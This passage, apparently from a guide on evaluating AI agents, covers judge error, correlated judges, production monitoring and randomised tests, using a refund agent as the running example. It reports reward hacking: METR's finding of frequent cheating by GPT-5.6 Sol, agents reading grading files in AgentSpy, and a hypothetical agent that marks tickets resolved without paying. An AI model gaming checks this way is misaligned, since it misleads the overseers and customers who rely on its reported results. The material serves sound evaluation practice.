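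If the judge is less accurate on one version than on the other, the sign can flip. Schultzberg gives an example in which the new version truly succeeds 65% of the time, two points more than the old one, but the judge is three points less sensitive to its correct answers:

| | True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 58.55% |
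| B, if judged as accurately as A | 65% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 60.25% |
| B, with lower sensitivity | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 58.30% |

The lower sensitivity reduces B's measured score by 1.95 points (3% of the 65% of runs it got correct), turning the 1.7-point gain into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Running more tasks doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. B's writing style could cause such a difference in sensitivity, and judges may also favour text from their own model.

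If the team knows the judge's error rates on each version, it can undo the distortion by solving the formula for *p*:

*p* = (judge's pass rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For B this gives (0.583 − 0.05) / 0.82, which is 65%. But the team has to estimate those error rates from runs that people have checked, which might take more work than it expects. With 400 correct runs from each version, the estimated difference in sensitivity has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the team could easily miss a real difference of three points.

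*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that measuring the judge's errors once, on A, and reusing them for B takes less work but makes comparisons worse. In three datasets, applying the old version's error rates to the new one multiplied the comparison's average error by 1.55 to 5.20. The study also compared three judges with the results of running the code, on 20 pairs of agent versions from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. The judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison in 32 of 60 combinations of judge and pair. In eight cases, someone relying on the judge's scores alone would have declared an upgrade that the test results could not establish. The paper recommends using judges for screening and checking paired outputs from both versions before a release. Whether judge scores can support a release rule also depends on how well they predict effects on users.

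### Why a second judge adds less than it seems to

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faulty refunds. If their misses are independent, both miss the same refund 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation *ρ*, and each check misses a share *m*, the joint rate is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both checks miss a faulty refund is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty refunds, 55 would get past both checks, instead of the 10 expected if their misses were uncorrelated. The second check would catch only 45% of the first one's misses, instead of the 90% the team expected.

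Language-model judges make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, which is about 3.5 here. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be less informative than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the correlation.

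Choosing better judges may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, as were models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated too. The cause might be similar training, ambiguous criteria or disagreement among the people who supplied the reference labels, but the data don't show which.

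For the refund team, checking a different source of evidence, such as the ledger, would probably help more than using a different model as judge. Two judges that read the same transcript will both see the acknowledgement and the message "refund issued", and both may pass the run. A ledger check can also fail if the ledger is out of date or the lookup uses the wrong order number, but a persuasive message from B will not cause either failure.

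### When the scoring rule decides the result

Verifiers can agree on what an agent did and still produce very different scores if their rules treat that behavior differently. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

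Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports the estimates under that rule and two alternatives:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |
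| Discard the runs | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |

The highest of these estimates is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the suspect runs removed some of the most informative tasks, and the resulting interval extends from less than two working days to more than five working years. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success under all three treatments.

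A refund agent could cheat in a simpler way: if a test checks only that the ticket's status is "resolved", B could change the status without paying the refund. The team should count this as a failure when deciding whether to release, since the customer hasn't been paid, and should also report how often it happens. It should decide how to count these cases before it sees the scores, because otherwise people will be tempted to choose the rule that favours the version they want to release.

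A benchmark's tests can also mark correct work as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so some of the models' apparent failures were due to faulty tests. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI deliberately audited the problems most likely to be faulty.

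Faulty tests can distort a comparison between two versions of an agent as well as a single version's score. Like a judge with low sensitivity, a test that accepts only one way of fixing a bug rejects other correct fixes, which lowers the score of whichever version produces them more often. Even when a patch works and passes the tests, a project's maintainers may refuse it because the code is hard to read or maintain.

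A verifier may also check less than its label suggests. In Gao's return tasks, 187 of 192 runs completed the return, but only 177 completed everything the customer had asked for. One agent returned a thermostat correctly but did not change a separate order for a mouse. A team that quotes the figure of 187 needs to say that it covers only the return. The return check covered the order's status, the items and the refund method, but did not establish that any money had moved.

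### What a verdict on one run can support

Suppose the team confirms that the refund for order 4190 never went through. It still doesn't know how often B's refunds go missing. To estimate that rate, it needs to check a random sample of refunds, because the ones it examines after customer complaints, like recorded incidents, can't supply it.

Abstentions can bias an estimate in the same way. If a verifier decides only the easy cases, their success rate may be higher than that of the whole queue. The team should report the undecided runs alongside the rest, or have people check a random sample of them.

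The ledger also doesn't show why the payment is missing. B may have sent the wrong account details, the harness may have dropped the request, or the payment service may have had an outage that would have affected A equally. To attribute the missing payment to the change from A to B, the team needs verified outcomes for both versions under comparable conditions.

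## Observation of agents in service

Once B is serving customers, the team can see how it handles tickets that nobody thought to include in a test, and what happens to the customers afterwards. These records are strong descriptive evidence about the version in service, but weak evidence about the effects of changing from A to B, because other things change at the same time. They provide no evidence about how an undeployed version will behave. A's records can help simulate B, but they contain none of B's behaviour.

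### What teams record

| Record | What it can show about a refund agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Which tools the agent called, and what they returned | What other programs did as a result of those calls |
| Tool errors | Refund requests that the payment service rejected | Refunds that went through but shouldn't have |
| Cost and time | Computation and waiting time per ticket | Whether the extra spending helped |
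| Hand-offs | Tickets the agent passed to a human | Tickets it should have passed on but kept |
| Complaints and ratings | Faults that customers noticed and reported | Customers who noticed nothing, or left without complaining |
| Delayed outcomes | Repeat contacts and disputed payments | Anything that happens after the team stops looking |

Traces are the most useful of these for finding out why something went wrong. Ge and colleagues give the example of Claude Research, an agent that searches for information and summarises it. Users complained that it missed facts that were easy to find, but its developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools. After adding tracing to the live service, the developers could find and fix the faults.

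Tools such as Langfuse store model calls, tool calls and delays in searchable form. OpenTelemetry, a shared standard, gives the same kinds of event the same names across agent frameworks. Even so, a long run can produce over 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Huo and colleagues also point out that agents can fail silently. A traditional program often stops with an error where it breaks, but an agent can make a bad decision early, continue without any error and finish with a wrong result. The refund team's count of tool errors could therefore stay flat while B pays the wrong customers.

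A trace can also be incomplete. If an agent runs a helper script, the trace records the command but not the files the script reads or the computers it contacts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded this activity from outside the agent, at the operating-system level. The study ran an agent three times on each of 77 benchmark tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. These rates don't carry over to agents in service, but the traces of those agents have the same gap. A refund agent with a few fixed tools has less room for hidden activity, and the payment service's log can cover much of it.

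### Which runs to review

Most teams cannot read every trace, so they usually start with flagged cases, such as complaints, tool errors and unusually large refunds. This finds faults efficiently, but flagged cases, like recorded incidents, do not show how common those faults are.

Suppose B handles 100,000 tickets in a month and the software flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers find faults in 600 of the flagged tickets, and in five of 500 tickets drawn at random from the other 98,000. At that 1% rate, about 980 unflagged tickets are faulty, so there are probably more faulty tickets outside the flagged group than inside it. The estimate for the whole month is about 1,580 faulty tickets, or 1.6%. Without the random sample, the team could not estimate the number of unflagged faulty tickets. Because the sample contains only five, that number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300.

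Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of review in *Wink* at Meta, where thousands of developers work with a coding agent inside their editor. They first read hundreds of runs that users had marked "Dislike" and sorted the faults into types, such as ignoring instructions, making unrequested changes, getting stuck in loops and repeatedly misusing tools. They then used a language model to look for these faults in about 43,000 randomly chosen runs from five weeks of use. The model found at least one fault in 29% of them.

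The 29% depends on the model that classified the faults, which looked only for the types on the list. The researchers required at least 80% of its detections to be correct. If 20% were wrong and the model missed nothing, the true rate would be about 23%, but any missed faults would raise that figure. The study doesn't measure whether the developers' tasks were eventually completed correctly, so the 29% may include cases that ended well and leave out others that ended badly.

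### What a sample with no failures can show

Suppose reviewers check *n* random runs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Random runs checked, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million tickets at that rate |
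|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

At five minutes per run, a person would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to check 100,000 runs. In practice, only an automatic check, such as a comparison with the payment ledger, can support a bound this low.

The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the check's specificity, *Sp*, which here is the share of failures it catches. After *n* clean results, the bound is 3/(*n* × *Sp*), so 100,000 clean results from a check that catches 60% of failures support a bound of 0.005%. They support no bound for a kind of failure that the check can't detect.

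The bound also doesn't cover conditions absent from the sample. A fault that appears only during the January sales won't show up in 100,000 runs from June. Tickets about the same courier outage aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tickets.

Frequent releases make it harder to establish a low upper bound on the failure rate, because each version needs its own failure-free record. If the company handles 20,000 tickets a week and changes the agent weekly, it can't use this method to show that any version's failure rate is below about 0.015%, even if it checks every ticket.

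### Slow changes in real use

Some changes emerge gradually as people get used to an agent and give it different work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but from October 2025 to January 2026 the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes.

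The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks, and the product was also changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users and tasks changed, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The records aren't enough to separate these explanations.

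Interruption rates can be hard to interpret. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that experienced users were less satisfied, since they also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something needs correcting. The experienced group also excludes people who tried the agent and gave up.

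The approval figures come from a period when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several plans started in a more automatic mode from 14 August 2026. The new default could explain any fall in approvals after that date, even if users' trust had not changed.

The study also covered 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents. Only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible, but the researchers often couldn't see what happened after a call. For example, they couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

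The researchers sampled individual tool calls, so agents that make many calls were overrepresented. If the refund team did the same, a ticket with 20 calls would be ten times as likely to appear in its sample as a ticket with two. To estimate how many customers have a problem, the team should sample tickets or customers.

Few studies follow other agents for this long. In their survey, Ge and colleagues placed only 37 of the 517 directly evaluated contributions in the categories for real engineering work or continuing use. The NEXUS system recorded events for about ten weeks, but its trial on real traces contained only 15 production tasks and had no labelled changes, so nobody could test whether NEXUS would detect drift.

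### Before and after a release

In the earlier pilot, a manager sent B the easier tickets. Suppose the company instead switches every ticket from A to B at the start of December. Nobody chooses which tickets B receives, but the holiday season brings a flood of simple questions about delivery dates. This example uses new illustrative figures:

| Illustrative figures | Easy tickets resolved | Hard tickets resolved | Easy tickets as share of total | All tickets resolved |
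|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in November | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| B in December | 78% | 38% | 80% | 70% |
| A in December (unobservable) | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% |

The resolution rate rises by ten points after the release, although B is two points worse than A on each kind of ticket. If the company had kept A, the rate would have risen by 12 points.

Separating easy tickets from hard ones exposes the problem here only because the example has just two kinds of ticket and nothing else changed. In a real December, deliveries might also be slower and customers less patient than in November, and either change could raise or lower the rates for easy and hard tickets. OpenAI's misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week under the same model, so a small change after a release is weak evidence about the new version. To measure B's effect, a team needs an experiment on users or a defensible substitute.

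A very large sample doesn't by itself show whether a difference comes from the model or from the tasks it was given. Nanda and colleagues compared runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at Meta. Opus failed to follow instructions in fewer runs (13.2%, compared with 18.7%) but got stuck in loops in more (3.6%, compared with 2.2%). Both differences had p-values below 0.00001, so chance is a poor explanation for them. But the researchers don't describe assigning the models at random. If developers tended to use Opus for harder tasks, the tasks could account for some of the extra loops.

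The same study shows why a good outcome after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention caused it. Wink is a system that watches the agent and sends it corrective advice when it detects a fault. A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs in which Wink intervened once. But the researchers noticed that when the advice arrived late, the agent had sometimes already recovered by itself. In a separate test, they let Wink detect faults but withheld its advice in a random subset of runs. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks without advice and 15.1% with it. The two results measure different things, and only the second compares runs with and without advice.

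### When the agent hands off its hardest cases

An agent's score can also improve because it stops handling difficult customers. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Nubank, a digital bank, in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. Nubank surveys customers immediately after a support conversation and scores its AI agents and human staff separately. The researchers note that a team can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases or frustrated customers straight to a human, but this automates fewer conversations.

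Suppose B receives 50 easy tickets and 50 hard ones, and satisfies the customer on 80% of the easy tickets and 40% of the hard ones. Its satisfaction rate is 60%. If it hands off 40 of the hard tickets to human staff, it satisfies 44 of the remaining 60 customers, or 73%, even though it is no better at the tickets it still handles. Customers may be better off if the staff are good at hard tickets, but the team has to measure satisfaction across all 100 tickets to find out.

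The refund company's own measure avoids this problem because it counts every hand-off as unresolved. But B gets credit for keeping a ticket that a human should have handled, as long as the customer doesn't write in again within a week.

At Nubank, satisfaction with the agent that answers questions about card deliveries rose by 37 points, and the share of customers served without a human rose by 29 percentage points. Some versions of the agent detected frustration and handed customers over earlier, which could have raised the satisfaction score by leaving fewer unhappy customers with the agent. But because the agent kept more cases overall, this selection effect is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

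It remains difficult to compare the agent with human staff. Satisfaction with four of the five agents in the study was one to ten points lower than with human experts. If the humans received the cases that were too hard for the agents, the gap would probably be larger on equally difficult cases.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

The refund company waits seven days before it counts a ticket as resolved. A dashboard that counts tickets sooner will overstate the resolution rate. Suppose, for illustration, that B closes 100 tickets without a hand-off, and 30 of the customers write in again within seven days, 18 of them in the first three. The dashboard shows 82% resolved on day three, but the final figure is 70%. If the team compares B's three-day-old tickets with A's finished ones from last month, B will look 12 points better even if the two versions are equally good. The team should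 compare tickets at the same age, or wait until B's are seven days old.

A satisfaction survey sent immediately after a conversation has a similar weakness. If B tells a customer that the refund is on its way, the customer may give a high rating before discovering that the money never arrived. People who answer the survey may also be more or less satisfied than those who don't, and sending more surveys won't show which if the same kinds of people keep ignoring them.

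Ticket data also exclude customers who have left. If B drives away the customers with the most difficult problems, its average result on the remaining tickets may improve. The team would need to track cancellations alongside resolutions to notice this.

### Two declines that Anthropic's tests missed

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that ran the models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could remove the most probable next word from the model's choices.

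Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group of users first, but these did not catch the decline. Anthropic writes that its evaluations were too noisy, and that the damage was harder to detect because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The early complaints were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company did not investigate until late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

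The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how servers divided the work increased that proportion, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code's active users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the period. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them to it. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, and privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

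Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another wave of complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings:

| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
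| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

The tests missed these problems for different reasons. Internal evaluations had correctly shown that lower effort made the agent faster and slightly less capable, but they couldn't show that users would dislike the trade-off. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed it. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made the bug hard to reproduce. The instruction about length had caused no decline in several weeks of evaluations at Anthropic.

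Users again reported problems, but engineers needed a controlled comparison to identify the effect of the length instruction. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%, and the company withdrew it.

By then, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions over the decline, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had begun looking into reports in early March but didn't resolve the last of the three problems until 20 April. Both accounts come from the developer, and they cover only declines that users noticed.

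The refund team would learn less from complaints when B's mistakes favour the customer. Someone refunded $419 for a $41.90 lamp has little reason to write in, so the team will probably find that mistake only by checking the payments itself.

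## Randomised experiments on users, and substitutes for them

An A/B test can show the refund team whether B causes a change in outcomes. Before the test starts, the team has to choose what to assign at random, which outcome to compare and how long to run the test.

### Customers, accounts or tickets

The simplest design assigns each ticket to version A or B by coin toss. But a customer who writes in twice may then get A the first time and B the second. If A handled the first ticket badly, the customer is already angry when B handles the second, and B's results partly reflect A's failure. Assigning each customer to one version for the whole test avoids this. If several employees of a business share one order history, the team should assign the whole account to one version.

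*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of coding agents that assigned a version to each new conversation and kept that version if the user returned to the conversation. Each test ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 user ratings per version. Assigning versions by conversation is reasonable when the outcome is a rating of that conversation. It is riskier for the refund team, because the effects of one ticket carry over to the same customer's next ticket.

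The team should then compare customers by the version assigned to them, even if some never received it. Suppose B crashes on its hardest tickets and the harness passes them to A. If the analyst counts those tickets under A, B's resolution rate goes up because it no longer includes them.

The choice of outcome can also change the conclusion. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compared a new version of a conversational assistant (1,346 users) with the old one (1,328 users). The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the rate of actual hand-offs barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Forecasting staff workload from the first measure would therefore have overestimated the saving.

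A test should normally cover whole weeks, since weekend tickets may differ from weekday ones. The refund team must then wait another seven days to see whether the last customers write in again. The team should also set the end date in advance. If it checks the result at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the result looks significant, the chance of declaring a difference where none exists rises from 5% to about 14%.

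### When one version affects the other's customers

Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop them from affecting each other afterwards. Statisticians call this interference. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests in which customers in both groups shared one pool of human operators for the cases that automation could not finish. This kept staffing equal, but each version could change how busy the operators were for both groups.

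Suppose 10,000 tickets arrive each week and the staff can answer 3,500 hand-offs a week on time. Agent A hands off 40% of its tickets and agent B hands off 30%.

| Illustrative figures | Hand-offs per week | Answered late |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 4,000 | 500 |
| Half on A, half on B | 3,500 | None in either group |
| Everyone on B | 3,000 | None |

The A/B test shows no difference in late answers because B reduces the staff's workload, which helps A's customers as much as B's. Switching everyone from A to B would still spare 500 customers a week from waiting.

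The company could give each group its own staff, or switch the whole service between A and B in randomly chosen blocks of a day or a week, so that everyone in the queue has the same version. Twenty blocks provide only 20 units of comparison, however many tickets each contains, and a backlog from one block can carry over into the next.

Memory can cause interference too. If both versions read and write the same notes on past tickets, A can reuse a solution that B found, which makes the versions look more alike than they are. Giving each version its own notes during the test prevents this. The support-automation study also compared its groups' traffic and escalation rates from before the experiment and found no material differences. This check can reveal faulty random assignment, but it can't detect interference, which begins only once the test starts.

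### How many tickets a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, each version needs about this many tickets:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / (*p*_B − *p*_A)²

*p*_A and *p*_B are the two resolution rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 60% to 61%, the team needs 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2379) / 0.0001, or about 37,500, tickets per version, so it should plan for 38,000.

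The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of tickets:

| Change to detect | Tickets per version | Time at 20,000 tickets a week | Time at 500 tickets a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution from 60% to 65% | 1,500 | About a day | 6 weeks |
| Resolution from 60% to 62% | 9,300 | 1 week | 37 weeks |
| Resolution from 60% to 61% | 38,000 | 4 weeks | Nearly 3 years |
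| Wrong payments from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 weeks | 18 years |

These times don't include the week spent waiting for repeat contacts. A small company will have replaced B several times before it can detect a one-point gain.

Even the larger company can't measure rare harms this way unless it keeps the same two versions in service for nearly six months. For harms ten times rarer, the test would need ten times as many tickets. If B does make twice as many wrong payments as A, the test would also harm about 24 customers in B's group through wrong payments that A would not have made.

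The formula assumes independent tickets. If the team randomly assigns customers rather than individual tickets, and each customer sends *m* tickets whose outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, it needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many tickets. With three tickets per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises from 38,000 to about 53,000.

Even very large companies have too little traffic to test every comparison they want. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test of user engagement with Meta's assistant takes seven days to produce a result, and that a typical experiment can resolve only a few of the comparisons teams want to make.

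### Shadow running and canary releases

Before giving B to half its customers, a cautious team tries shadow running, in which B receives a copy of each live message and writes a reply that nobody sends. The harness blocks or simulates any action that would change something, such as a refund. B can still look up the order's current state, so the team doesn't have to reconstruct old tool data as it would in a deployment simulation.

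Shadow running B can expose crashes, slow replies and refund requests that differ from A's. Like a deployment simulation, it provides causal evidence about B's next reply but not about whether B would have resolved the ticket.

In a canary release, B serves a small share of real customers while the team watches for problems and stays ready to switch back. Gupta and colleagues recommend starting with 1% to 5% of traffic. If there are 20,000 tickets a week, B handles 200 of them at 1%. A fault triggered by one ticket in 100 then has an 87% chance of occurring at least once in the first week. For a fault triggered by one ticket in 1,000, the chance is 18%. In either case, someone also has to notice the fault when it occurs.

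A canary provides causal evidence about customers only if those who get B are chosen at random. Many companies start with their own employees or with customers who asked for early access, and both groups may differ from everyone else. Some gradual releases have a purpose other than comparison. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic ran the old and new versions of its research agent side by side and moved traffic over slowly, so that an update would not disrupt runs already under way.

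Even a randomised canary is imprecise. With 200 tickets on B and 19,800 on A, the 95% interval for the difference in resolution rate extends about seven points either way. The assistant test was also a randomised release, with 1,346 users on the new version at its 5% stage. The share of problems that users solved without human help rose by 5.1 points, with an interval from −2 to +12. The gain was smaller at a later stage, but there were enough users to measure it well.

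Increasing B's share of tickets during a test can bias the comparison if the tickets also get easier or harder. Suppose A and B are equally good and 10,000 tickets arrive each week. In the first week both versions resolve 60%, and B takes 5% of the tickets. In the second week the tickets are easier, both versions resolve 70%, and B takes half. Combining the two weeks gives B a resolution rate of 69% and A a rate of 63%, because most of B's tickets came from the easier week. The team can avoid this error by calculating the difference within each week and then averaging the differences.

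### Experiments on support agents in service

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at T-Tech with most of the details a reader needs. The company's support agent answers questions about a referral programme. For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the agent or to the older bot, which follows fixed procedures, and collected about 17,500 conversations in each group.

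The share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, a gain of 17.5 points with a 95% interval of 16.4 to 18.8. Treating every conversation as independent would narrow the interval slightly, to about 16.6 to 18.4, but the wider interval is more believable because some customers probably had several conversations.

Conversations can close without the problem being solved, so the researchers also tracked repeat contact within 48 hours. It fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which makes it less likely that the agent was just ending conversations without helping. Operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. In a separate review of 722 segments of the agent's conversations, experts found critical errors in 0.7%, with an interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. This sample can support a limit on the rate of common critical errors, but it is too small to rule out rare ones.

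An earlier nine-day trial compared the same agent and bot, along with three other candidates, and found a gain of 21.1 points. The two trials ran at different times and used different units of measurement, customers in the first and conversations in the second. A company should therefore expect some variation even between well-run experiments on the same change.

Nubank's experiments cover more kinds of support, but the published account leaves out much of what a reader would need to check them. Nubank turns the answers to its satisfaction survey into a transactional net promoter score. This is the percentage of enthusiastic respondents minus the percentage of critical ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Gupta and colleagues report these changes in A/B tests:

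| Nubank agent | Change in net promoter score | Change in share served without a human |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 |

The score would rise by 37 points if 18.5% of respondents moved from critical to enthusiastic, so a 37-point rise doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied.

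Gupta and colleagues don't state whether Nubank assigned customers or conversations to each version, how many it included, or how wide the intervals were. If half of respondents were enthusiastic and 30% were critical, about 45 answers per version would be enough to distinguish a gain of 37 points from zero, but a gain of 4.5 points would need about 2,900. The three largest gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but readers can't judge whether the credit-limit result is.

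The baseline for the card-delivery agent is also unclear. One passage compares the agent with earlier variants of itself, and another compares it with Nubank's older support system. The first variant could only search help articles and transfer customers to a human, while later ones could track a delivery and order a replacement card. If the first variant was the baseline, much of the gain may have come from the new tools rather than better prompts or a better model. Nubank also tried about ten variants, and the best result among many tends to overstate the true gain.

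Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall in self-service with the product explainer to temporary failures in requests to the language model. If customers experienced those failures, the fall should count as part of that version's measured effect. Whether the fall would continue depends on whether the failures continue.

### When users' own estimates point the wrong way

Asking people whether an agent helps them is much cheaper than running an experiment, but a METR trial in early 2025 gave a strong reason to distrust their answers. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When the tools were allowed, they mostly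 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The 95% interval on the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, and an AI tool can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Describing each task before it was randomly assigned protected the result from this problem.

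The trial tested models from early 2025, so as a measurement of AI tools it is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

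METR considers these results unreliable because developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, which a growing number of developers were unwilling to do. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those that AI speeds up most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

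Holding back a task before it is randomly assigned narrows the set of tasks the result applies to. Dropping one afterwards is worse, because it can make the two groups unlike each other. One developer in METR's second study completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The refund team would have the same problem if its records left out customers who gave up on B halfway through a conversation.

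METR is considering assigning each developer to one condition for all their work. This would stop developers from choosing tasks according to the condition they hoped for. However, even more of them might refuse to join, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's speed-up doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

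### Comparing places and periods

Sometimes a company can't randomise, perhaps because it has already released B or because its software can't run two versions at once. It can still estimate the effect if it makes an assumption about what would have happened under A.

Difference-in-differences uses a group that did not switch. Suppose the company gives B to all its French customers in December and keeps A in Germany:

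| Illustrative resolution rates | November | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (A, then B) | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Germany (A in both months) | 55% | 67% | +12 points |

The estimated effect of B is the French change minus the German one:

(70 − 60) − (67 − 55) = −2 points

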